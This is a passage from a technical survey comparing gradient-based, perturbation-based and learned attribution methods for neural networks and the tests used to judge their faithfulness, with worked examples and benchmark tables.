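Saturation also affects large networks. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, removed pixels from ImageNet photographs in order of attribution and measured how quickly Inception's confidence fell. SmoothGrad scored 0.378 (higher is better), slightly below the 0.400 for a random order, while integrated gradients scored 0.881. Part of this gap comes from the test, which replaced pixels with the same blurred image that integrated gradients used as its baseline. With random noise as the replacement, SmoothGrad scored 0.856 and integrated gradients 0.916.

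Integrated gradients avoids saturation by adding a baseline, but the baseline causes other problems. Each pixel's attribution includes the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), which is zero wherever the input equals the baseline. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a black cat get no attribution, however much the model relies on them. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) argue in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* that constant, averaged and blurred baselines all introduce assumptions about colour, texture or frequency that do not match the model's behaviour.

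Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The score alone is not enough, because someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions would then include traces of the microscope. For text they use all-zero embeddings, which do not correspond to any real word. The choice is easier when there is a natural comparison, which photographs often lack. Someone who asks why "not bad" scores higher than "bad" should use "bad" as the baseline, and the whole difference of 0.8 then correctly goes to "not".

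The path can also cause problems. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant for text that replaces the straight line with a non-linear path, because points halfway between a blank and a word do not represent real text. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) investigates why path methods produce noisy maps of images and adapts the path to reduce the noise. Neither variant changes the model.

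One well-known test retrains the model, but only to evaluate the explanations. It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in a data set, trains a new classifier on what remains, and measures its accuracy. Many popular methods did no better than random in this test. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that negative attributions explain this result. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with strongly negative scores in place, and the new classifier can still learn to recognize the object from them. In their example, removing the pixels with the largest scores regardless of sign lowered accuracy to 6% below the level for random removal. The original result is therefore weak evidence against gradient methods.

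### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attributions change when the data are merely recorded on a different scale. Suppose a neuron computes 2x, and a pixel of 0.5 gives an output of 1. If every pixel is now 1 lower, the pixel becomes −0.5, and a neuron that computes 2x + 2 still outputs 1. The two models make identical predictions for the same picture. These are their attributions:

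| Method | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline (0, then −1) | 1 | 1 |

The researchers found the same pattern for a network that recognises handwritten digits. SmoothGrad passed when the method it averaged passed, and failed otherwise. PatternAttribution passed because it relies on covariances, which do not change when every input shifts by the same amount.

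They then shifted the pixels by different amounts, in a checkerboard pattern. The checkerboard appeared in the maps for gradient times input and for integrated gradients with every baseline they tried, including black. With a suitable shift, they could make a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

Someone who controls the preprocessing can therefore manipulate an explanation without changing a prediction. With integrated gradients, users can prevent this by applying the same shift to the baseline, but only if they know about the shift. The differences xᵢ − xᵢ′ and the gradients along the path then stay the same, and so does the attribution. Kindermans and colleagues recommend normalising the data, which removes some shifts but not all possible transformations.

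### Scrambling the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised a test of this that replaces the network's weights with random numbers, working back from the last layer, and Sixt and colleagues applied it to PatternAttribution. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a large network can memorise, and compared the maps from these networks with those from normally trained ones.

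Gradient maps changed considerably in both tests, and SmoothGrad maps did too when the labels were random. Guided Backpropagation, which alters the backward pass, gave almost the same maps regardless of how the weights changed. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. But the signed attributions had almost no correlation with the original ones as soon as the top layers were random. The outline remains because gradient times input multiplies by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies by the input's difference from a baseline. A map that displays only the size of each attribution hides the changes in sign, so a person judging it by eye could mistake a random network's explanation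 for a trained one's.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. If a photograph contains one object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce a map of that object. The paper therefore uses images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed this version, producing maps that highlighted the correct object and differed from those of a random network. This weakens the case against Guided Backpropagation, but finding the object that matters is easier than showing why the network chose one label over another.

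### Gradients from queries alone

Someone with only query access can still use these methods approximately. GEEX, the method that Cai and Wunder introduce, estimates integrated gradients as follows:

1. Pick a random point on the line between the baseline and the image.
2. Add random noise ε to every pixel and query the model for its score.
3. Multiply the score by εᵢ/σ² for each pixel i. If brightening a pixel tends to raise the score, these products are positive on average.
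4. Average the products over all the queries and multiply by (xᵢ − xᵢ′).

Without the path, the average of F(x + ε) · εᵢ/σ² converges to the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is what SmoothGrad computes. Consistent with this, the estimate's test score on MNIST is 0.883 and SmoothGrad's is 0.884.

To see how close GEEX comes to true integrated gradients, Cai and Wunder compared the two in their pixel removal test, with 5,000 queries per explanation (higher is better):

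| Images and replacement for removed pixels | Random order | Integrated gradients | GEEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, baseline | 0.309 | 0.943 | 0.947 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), baseline | 0.357 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet, baseline | 0.400 | 0.881 | 0.795 |
| ImageNet, random noise | 0.743 | 0.916 | 0.906 |

For small images, the estimate does about as well as integrated gradients. Cai and Wunder attribute its slight lead to the 5,000 points it samples along the path, far more than integrated gradients uses. For ImageNet it falls behind, by a margin that depends on the replacement. Inception's input has about 268,000 numbers, so 5,000 queries cannot determine every derivative. GEEX blurs its noise so that neighbouring pixels change together, which makes the estimate more stable but less exact. Its score approached that of integrated gradients with more queries. The test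 measures only how well a map ranks pixels, so two maps with quite different values could score equally well.

*Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* also approximates gradients from a model's outputs alone, but uses an image generator to keep the estimate close to realistic images.

GEEX cannot add noise to a word. Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025), in *GEFA*, therefore estimate gradients in a "proxy space" instead of on the input itself, so the method works for any type of input. They show that its results are unbiased estimates of Shapley values, even though it follows a path like integrated gradients. In the "not bad" example, if a and b are the probabilities of keeping "not" and "bad", the average score is exactly 0.5 − 0.4b + 0.8ab, and every query uses whole words. Raising both probabilities together from 0 to 1 and adding up the gradients gives 0.4 for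 "not" and 0 for "bad". When it uses probabilities instead of fractions of a word, this procedure gives the Shapley values for any number of words.

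## How the methods compare in access, cost and accuracy

The table lists what each method requires of the model and how much computing it takes. A GPU-hour is one graphics card working for one hour. The figures come from papers published between 2015 and 2024, so hardware differences explain part of the gaps between rows.

| Method | Access | What it learns, and when | Architectural change | Retraining | One-off cost | Per-sample cost |
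|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Queries | A linear surrogate, for every prediction | None | No | None | 1,000 to 5,000 queries and a small regression |
| Prediction difference analysis | Queries that return probabilities, and a supply of images | A model of image patches, once per kind of image | None | No | Averages and covariances of about 25,000 patches | About 462,000 queries for a 224 by 224 image |
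| PatternNet and PatternAttribution | Weights, an altered backward pass and example inputs | A direction for every neuron, once per model | None | No | 12 to 16 GPU-hours for VGG-16 | About one backward pass |
| Gradient, gradient times input | Gradients | Nothing | None | No | None | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Gradients | Nothing | None | No | None | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
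| GEEX | Queries | Nothing | None | No | None | About 5,000 queries |
| FastSHAP | Queries | An explainer network and a stand-in for the model, once per model | None | No | 2 to 12 GPU-hours | One forward pass of the explainer |
| Explainer with a mask for each class | Gradients | An explainer network, once per model | None | No | Up to two days | One forward pass of the explainer |
| Saliency guided training | Control of training | The model's own weights, during training | None | Yes | About three times normal training | One backward pass |
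| Class activation mapping | Control of training | New final layers, during fine-tuning | Last layers replaced | Yes | Fine-tuning on 1.3 million images | One forward pass |
| Converted B-cos network | Control of training | The model's own weights, during fine-tuning | Every layer | Yes | Up to 90 epochs | About one backward pass |
| Contextual explanation network | Control of training | Weights of a linear model, during training | New output layer and second input | Yes | Up to 19% more training time | One forward pass |

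Only the last four methods retrain the model, and saliency guided training does so without changing the architecture.

### When patterns pay off

PatternAttribution does most of its computation in advance, while prediction difference analysis repeats its computation for every image. Kindermans and colleagues used four graphics cards for three to four hours, which makes 12 to 16 GPU-hours. Zintgraf and colleagues needed 70 minutes per image for VGG. If they used a single card, the break-even point lies between

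12 × 60 / 70 ≈ 10 images and 16 × 60 / 70 ≈ 14 images

Once the patterns are computed, each PatternAttribution map takes about one backward pass, which is too little time to affect the comparison. In elapsed time, with all four GPUs running in parallel, computing the patterns saves time overall after three or four images.

Faster versions of prediction difference analysis move the break-even point a long way:

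| Version | Time per VGG image | Images before patterns cost less |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ten samples per window | 70 minutes | 10 to 14 |
| Zhou and Kainz, one query per window | About 7 minutes, if time falls in line with queries | 103 to 137 |
| Gu and Tresp, contextual version | 43 seconds | About 1,000 to 1,340 |

The estimate ignores differences between the cards and leaves out the programmer's time if the network contains layers for which PatternAttribution has no rule yet. The patch model can serve several classifiers, but a team that updates its network every week would have to estimate new patterns each time. The estimate also treats the two kinds of map as interchangeable, although they measure different things.

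Newer hardware has made all of these methods faster. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which proposes new rules for the backward pass, gives timings for a vision transformer on one A100 card. A gradient map took 0.02 seconds, SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies took 1.12 seconds, and KernelSHAP with about 2,200 queries took 6.71 seconds. At KernelSHAP's rate of around 330 queries a second, LIME's 1,000 queries would take about 3 seconds, and the 462,000 queries of prediction difference analysis would take about 23 minutes.

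### Different neighbourhoods, one kind of fit

Although LIME uses queries and SmoothGrad uses gradients, the two can compute the same thing. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves this for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. C-LIME adds normally distributed noise g to the input and fits a linear model to the outputs F(x + g) by least squares. If the noise is independent for each feature and has variance σ², the best coefficient for feature i is

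wᵢ = cov( F(x + g), gᵢ ) / σ²

SmoothGrad averages the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ over the same noisy copies. By Stein's lemma, this average equals the same covariance divided by σ². The two methods therefore give the same explanation in expectation if they use the same noise. GEEX uses this identity to estimate gradients from queries.

For "not bad", with the formula F(a, b) = 0.5 − 0.4b + 0.8ab, both methods give 0.8 to "not" and 0.4 to "bad" at any noise level. A single run of either method can give other values because it uses a limited number of copies.

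The identity fails for functions with jumps. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at the input, the gradient is zero at practically every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns zero. C-LIME uses outputs from both sides of the jump and returns a slope of about 0.4/σ. This is why LIME, unlike SmoothGrad, can explain a random forest, whose output changes only in jumps.

The paper also proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give similar explanations for nearby inputs. This result does not apply to LIME's default code for tables, where a tiny change in a measurement can move it into another bin.

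A 2022 paper by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju extends the idea to eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion (hiding one part at a time), SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. All eight approximate the model with a simple function, and they differ only in the neighbourhood where they do so and in how they measure the error. The paper also proves that no method can be best in every neighbourhood. People who disagree about which method is right may therefore be disagreeing about which changes to the input matter.

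PatternAttribution does not fit this scheme. In the electrode example, the model is linear, so its best linear approximation has weights of 1 and −1 in every neighbourhood. But PatternAttribution assigns the second electrode zero attribution, because it also uses information about how the inputs vary together, which no approximation of the model alone could provide.

### Where "not bad" misleads

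On the two-word review, each method gives values of either 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.4 and 0. The agreement within each group depends on the example, as two variations show.

One variation replaces the term 0.8ab with 0.8a²b. This changes only the values for fractions of a word. The scores of all four real texts stay the same because a is either 0 or 1 in each of them. In the other variation, three words raise the score by 0.6 when they appear together and have no effect otherwise.

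| Method | "not" and "bad", original | "not" and "bad", with a²b | Each of the three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gradient | 0.8, 0.4 | 1.6, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients from the empty text | 0.4, 0 | 0.53, −0.13 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.2 |
| LIME, all texts weighted equally | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.15 |

With a²b, the gradient methods give different results, although the model scores every possible review as before. This is because they respond to the model's behaviour at inputs between reviews, which don't correspond to any possible review. With three words, LIME's values differ from the Shapley values. Under Mardaoui and Garreau's approximation for long texts, LIME would give each word about 0.18.

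The four scores don't determine an answer for PatternAttribution at all, because patterns depend on the other reviews in the data.

### An image benchmark

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a photograph, so benchmarks measure something else that a good map ought to achieve. *Playing the Network Backward* uses 565 test images from 50 ImageNet classes, each with a mask that marks the pixels of the object. Three of its measures are:

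- Pointing game: the share of images for which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object (higher is better).
- Pixel flipping: the average class score, before the softmax, while a program replaces the top-ranked fifth of the pixels with an average colour (lower is better).
- Selectivity: the average class score while a program replaces patches of 39 by 39 pixels, in order of their total attribution, until none remain (lower is better).

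These are the results for a vision transformer (ViT) and VGG-16:

| | Pointing game, ViT | Pointing game, VGG-16 | Pixel flipping, ViT | Pixel flipping, VGG-16 | Selectivity, ViT | Selectivity, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 36.1% | 73.8% | 8.08 | 10.96 | 6.03 | 6.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.6% | 78.2% | 7.02 | 9.24 | 5.03 | 5.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.3% | 77.0% | 7.93 | 11.89 | 5.71 | 6.44 |
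| LIME | 89.7% | 97.2% | 7.68 | 12.62 | 5.38 | 5.79 |

LIME scores highest in the pointing game on both networks by a wide margin, and SmoothGrad scores highest at pixel flipping. For VGG-16, LIME comes last at pixel flipping, behind even the plain gradient, but it practically ties with SmoothGrad for first place when the test removes square patches instead of single pixels. The maps are the same in both tests, but LIME gives all the pixels in a superpixel the same score, so its map doesn't show which of them to remove first. Gradient maps score each pixel separately, so removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves scattered holes, which probably disrupt the network more than one solid hole of the same size.

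The pointing game has the opposite bias, because when a superpixel shares the top score, the method gets a point if any part of that superpixel touches the object. KernelSHAP, which also uses superpixels, scored 96.1% on the transformer, the best result of all. When the researchers instead picked one pixel at random from the top region, KernelSHAP fell behind one of the paper's own methods. LIME's lead probably shrinks under this rule too.

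In other respects the comparison was a little unfair to LIME. The researchers tried three noise levels for SmoothGrad and four step counts for integrated gradients on separate images, but ran LIME with a single setting of 80 superpixels and 1,000 samples. The kernel width was 0.25, the value that Tan and colleagues criticised, but the distance here is on a different scale, and a copy of the image that has lost half its superpixels keeps at least a quarter of the full weight.

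An object mask is also a doubtful standard for judging an explanation. An accurate map for the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies would score poorly in the pointing game, because it would highlight the snow instead of the animal.

The benchmark includes neither prediction difference analysis nor PatternAttribution, so it can't rank the three learned methods against one another.

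### Deleting words or replacing them

For text, the choice of how to remove words can decide which method wins. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test explanations as follows:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attributions.
2. Either delete all the other tokens or replace them with tokens from other examples in the data set.
3. Record how much of the model's original prediction survives.
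4. Do the same for 50 random selections of the same size, and count how many of them the explanation beats. This share is the win rate, and an explanation no better than chance would get about 50%.

They tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples from each of four English data sets. One of these, e-SNLI, requires the model to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. These are the win rates there for Llama 3.2:

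| | Deleting the other tokens | Replacing the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention has a narrow lead with deletion but does worse than random with replacement, while the gradient's win rate hardly changes. Long film reviews showed the reverse effect. For the same model, attention's win rate rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four fifths of a long review badly damages the text, whereas replacement preserves its length.

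In five of the 28 combinations of model and data set for attention, the choice between deletion and replacement moved the result across 55%, the paper's threshold for positive evidence. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations had a win rate below 50%, and the paper calls these explanations "anti-faithful". The label is too strong for some of them, since half of the 18 had win rates of at least 45%, but others clearly failed. For a review praising a "gorgeous, witty, seductive" film, the gradient ranked "a" as the top word for Llama 3.1, and this explanation did worse than every random selection.

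A smaller comparison on BERT includes LIME and integrated gradients. The measure is sufficiency, the share of the prediction that the top tokens preserve:

(score with only the top tokens − score for empty text) / (score for the full text − score for empty text)

| | Short film reviews (SST-2) | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.617 | 0.182 | 0.450 |
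| Integrated gradients | 0.492 | 0.149 | 0.406 |
| Attention weights | 0.398 | 0.385 | 0.352 |
| Gradient | 0.394 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LIME ranks first on short reviews and third on long ones, while the gradient ranks last on short reviews and first on long ones. One likely reason is that LIME has to estimate hundreds of coefficients for a long review, though the experiment did not test this.

Basu and Chakraborty also calculated the percentage of examples in which a method beat random selections by a statistically significant margin. This was 57.4% for the gradient and 33.2% for attention on long reviews, 11.4% for LIME on short ones, and 0% for every other entry in the table. A method could clearly beat chance on 9% of the examples and still get 0%, because each example was compared with only 100 random selections. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/101, and after the correction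 for testing 500 examples, none can count as significant unless about 50 of them reach that value.

Sufficiency also works badly for words that depend on each other. In "not bad", keeping only "not" gives a score of 0.5, the same as the empty text, so its sufficiency is zero. Keeping only "bad" gives −1. Any explanation that selects only one word of this review fails the test.

Agreement with human annotators does not help to choose between the methods either. Basu and Chakraborty found practically no correlation between win rates and overlap with the words that e-SNLI annotators had marked as justifying each answer. This weakens any ranking based on human highlights, including the one that favoured LIME-LLM.

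### Tests that resemble the methods they judge

A deletion test is biased toward methods that work by removal. If a method ranks words by how far the score falls without each one, its top word is by definition the best first word to delete. The method can lose this advantage at later steps, when several words are missing at once.

Infidelity, another common measure, checks the numbers as well as the order. It removes random parts of the input and compares the actual drop in the score with the sum of the attributions for the removed parts. The result is the average squared error, so lower is better. "Not bad" has three possible removals:

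| Words removed | Actual drop | Drop predicted by 0.8 and 0.4 | Drop predicted by 0.4 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

If the test removes one word at a time, the gradient's values of 0.8 and 0.4 have no error, and the Shapley values of 0.4 and 0 have an error of 0.16. If the test is equally likely to remove the first word, the second word or both, the gradient's error rises to 0.21 and the Shapley values' error falls to 0.11. Changing which words the test removes therefore reverses the ranking for the same model and explanations.

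Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use infidelity and three removal tests to compare LIME, gradient times input and three other methods with a score of their own. For each token in a prompt, their score is

log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with this token unknown) ]

This is essentially prediction difference analysis with log probabilities. The lower term averages over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely that token is given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts from left to right, so it does not directly provide this likelihood. Shilpika and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of the replacement given the earlier words by the probability of the later words given the replacement, then divide by the sum of these products over all replacements. The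 explained model replaces the patch model, so nothing needs to be trained.

Prediction difference analysis needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which chatbots do not normally provide. It also takes a lot of computation, because with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3.2, a 30-token prompt requires almost four million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest averaging over only the most likely replacements.

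In one example, a small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a question about the launch of the Cassini space probe. The prompt began with "Passage", which the model splits into two tokens, and the second token had a negative score. The scores favored an ending that would turn the word into something like "Sentence". When the researchers replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", without changing the model, it answered clearly that the year was 1997.

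On six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the prediction difference score usually did better than the other methods or came close. But the comparison covers only seven prompts, and the deletion test replaces tokens, much as the score itself does. The results show that prediction difference analysis can work for generated text, but they are weak evidence that it beats LIME there.

Some tests try to avoid sharp removals by using each token's attribution as the probability of keeping it. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that these tests keep more of the text for a method with higher scores, which can improve its result even if its ranking is no better. If one method scores "not" at 0.8 and "bad" at 0.6, the test keeps an average of 1.4 of the two words. If another method scores them at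 0.4 and 0.3, the ranking is the same, but the test keeps an average of only 0.7.

Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. To keep half of the text in this example, the power for the first method is 2, and its scores become 0.64 and 0.36. Huang and Chan then repeat the comparison for other shares. Under this rule, their own gradient-based method did well in tests that remove important tokens from the input to Llama and Mistral models. In tests that keep the important tokens, no method dominated.

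### Planted faults

A more direct test is to build a model with a known fault and see if the explanation reveals it. The wolves in the snow and the white circles on pictures of sunglasses were both tests of this kind. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* applies the idea more systematically, to models that learned to rely on backgrounds, models trained on wrong labels, networks with partly randomised weights, and inputs unlike the training data.

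The tested methods could reveal when a model relied on the background. They did not reliably identify training examples with wrong labels, and explanations from methods that alter the backward pass barely changed when the weights in the upper layers were randomised. In a user study, participants mostly failed to recognise faulty models from the attributions and relied on the models' predictions instead.

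These results fit how attributions work. A map can highlight a background because the background occupies particular pixels, but a wrong label is a fact about the training data and corresponds to no region of the image.

Planted faults give only part of the correct answer. The researchers know that the model should rely on the background, but not how much each background pixel contributes. They also know what to look for, unlike someone inspecting a real model.

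*Playing the Network Backward* repeats the test with random weights and includes LIME. The table shows two kinds of similarity between the maps before and after the researchers randomised VGG-16's convolutional and linear layers. Values near zero mean that the map changed completely:

| | Order of the pixels | Pattern of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 |
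| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 |

LIME's maps keep nearly the same edges whatever the network has learned, because the superpixels come from the photograph. The scores inside those edges change much more, so a visible outline is as poor a guide here as it is with integrated gradients. The gradient's low values show that it depends on the weights, as an explanation must, but not that it is accurate.

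### Training a model to test an explanation

Some evaluations of explanation methods involve retraining, although the methods themselves don't require it. Remove and Retrain, a 2019 test by Hooker and colleagues, trains a new classifier on images without the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest. Many popular methods did no better than random. Because the new classifier is trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in its accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information. But testing four methods at five levels of removal takes 20 training runs, and the final measurement doesn't use the classifier that needed explaining.

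F-Fidelity (2025) makes a smaller change by fine-tuning the explained model on damaged inputs before the test. Basu and Chakraborty object that the results then apply to the fine-tuned model rather than the one in use. They also report that F-Fidelity takes hours per data set, while their own test takes minutes and leaves the model unchanged.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, also train a second model, but they use it to evaluate attributions. They extract attributions from a trained translation model, the teacher, and feed them into the attention mechanism of a smaller, untrained student. If the attributions describe how the teacher connects source words to translated words, they should help the student produce the same translations. They measure this by the student's gain in BLEU, a score for overlap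 with a reference translation.

The experiments covered translation into English from German, French and Arabic. Attention weights and two methods that use the teacher's internal layers gave some of the largest gains. Plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave smaller and less consistent gains.

This reverses the earlier results for translation, in which smoothed and integrated gradients did better than attention weights. The student's design may explain the difference, because the student receives the attributions through its attention mechanism, and a map made of attention weights is already in a suitable form for that. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found supporting evidence when they trained another transformer to reproduce the maps. The more accurately it could reproduce a method's maps, the more those maps helped the student. Their test therefore measures how useful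 an attribution is to another transformer, not how faithfully it describes the teacher. They kept the teacher's weights fixed and trained only the student and the network that reproduces the maps.
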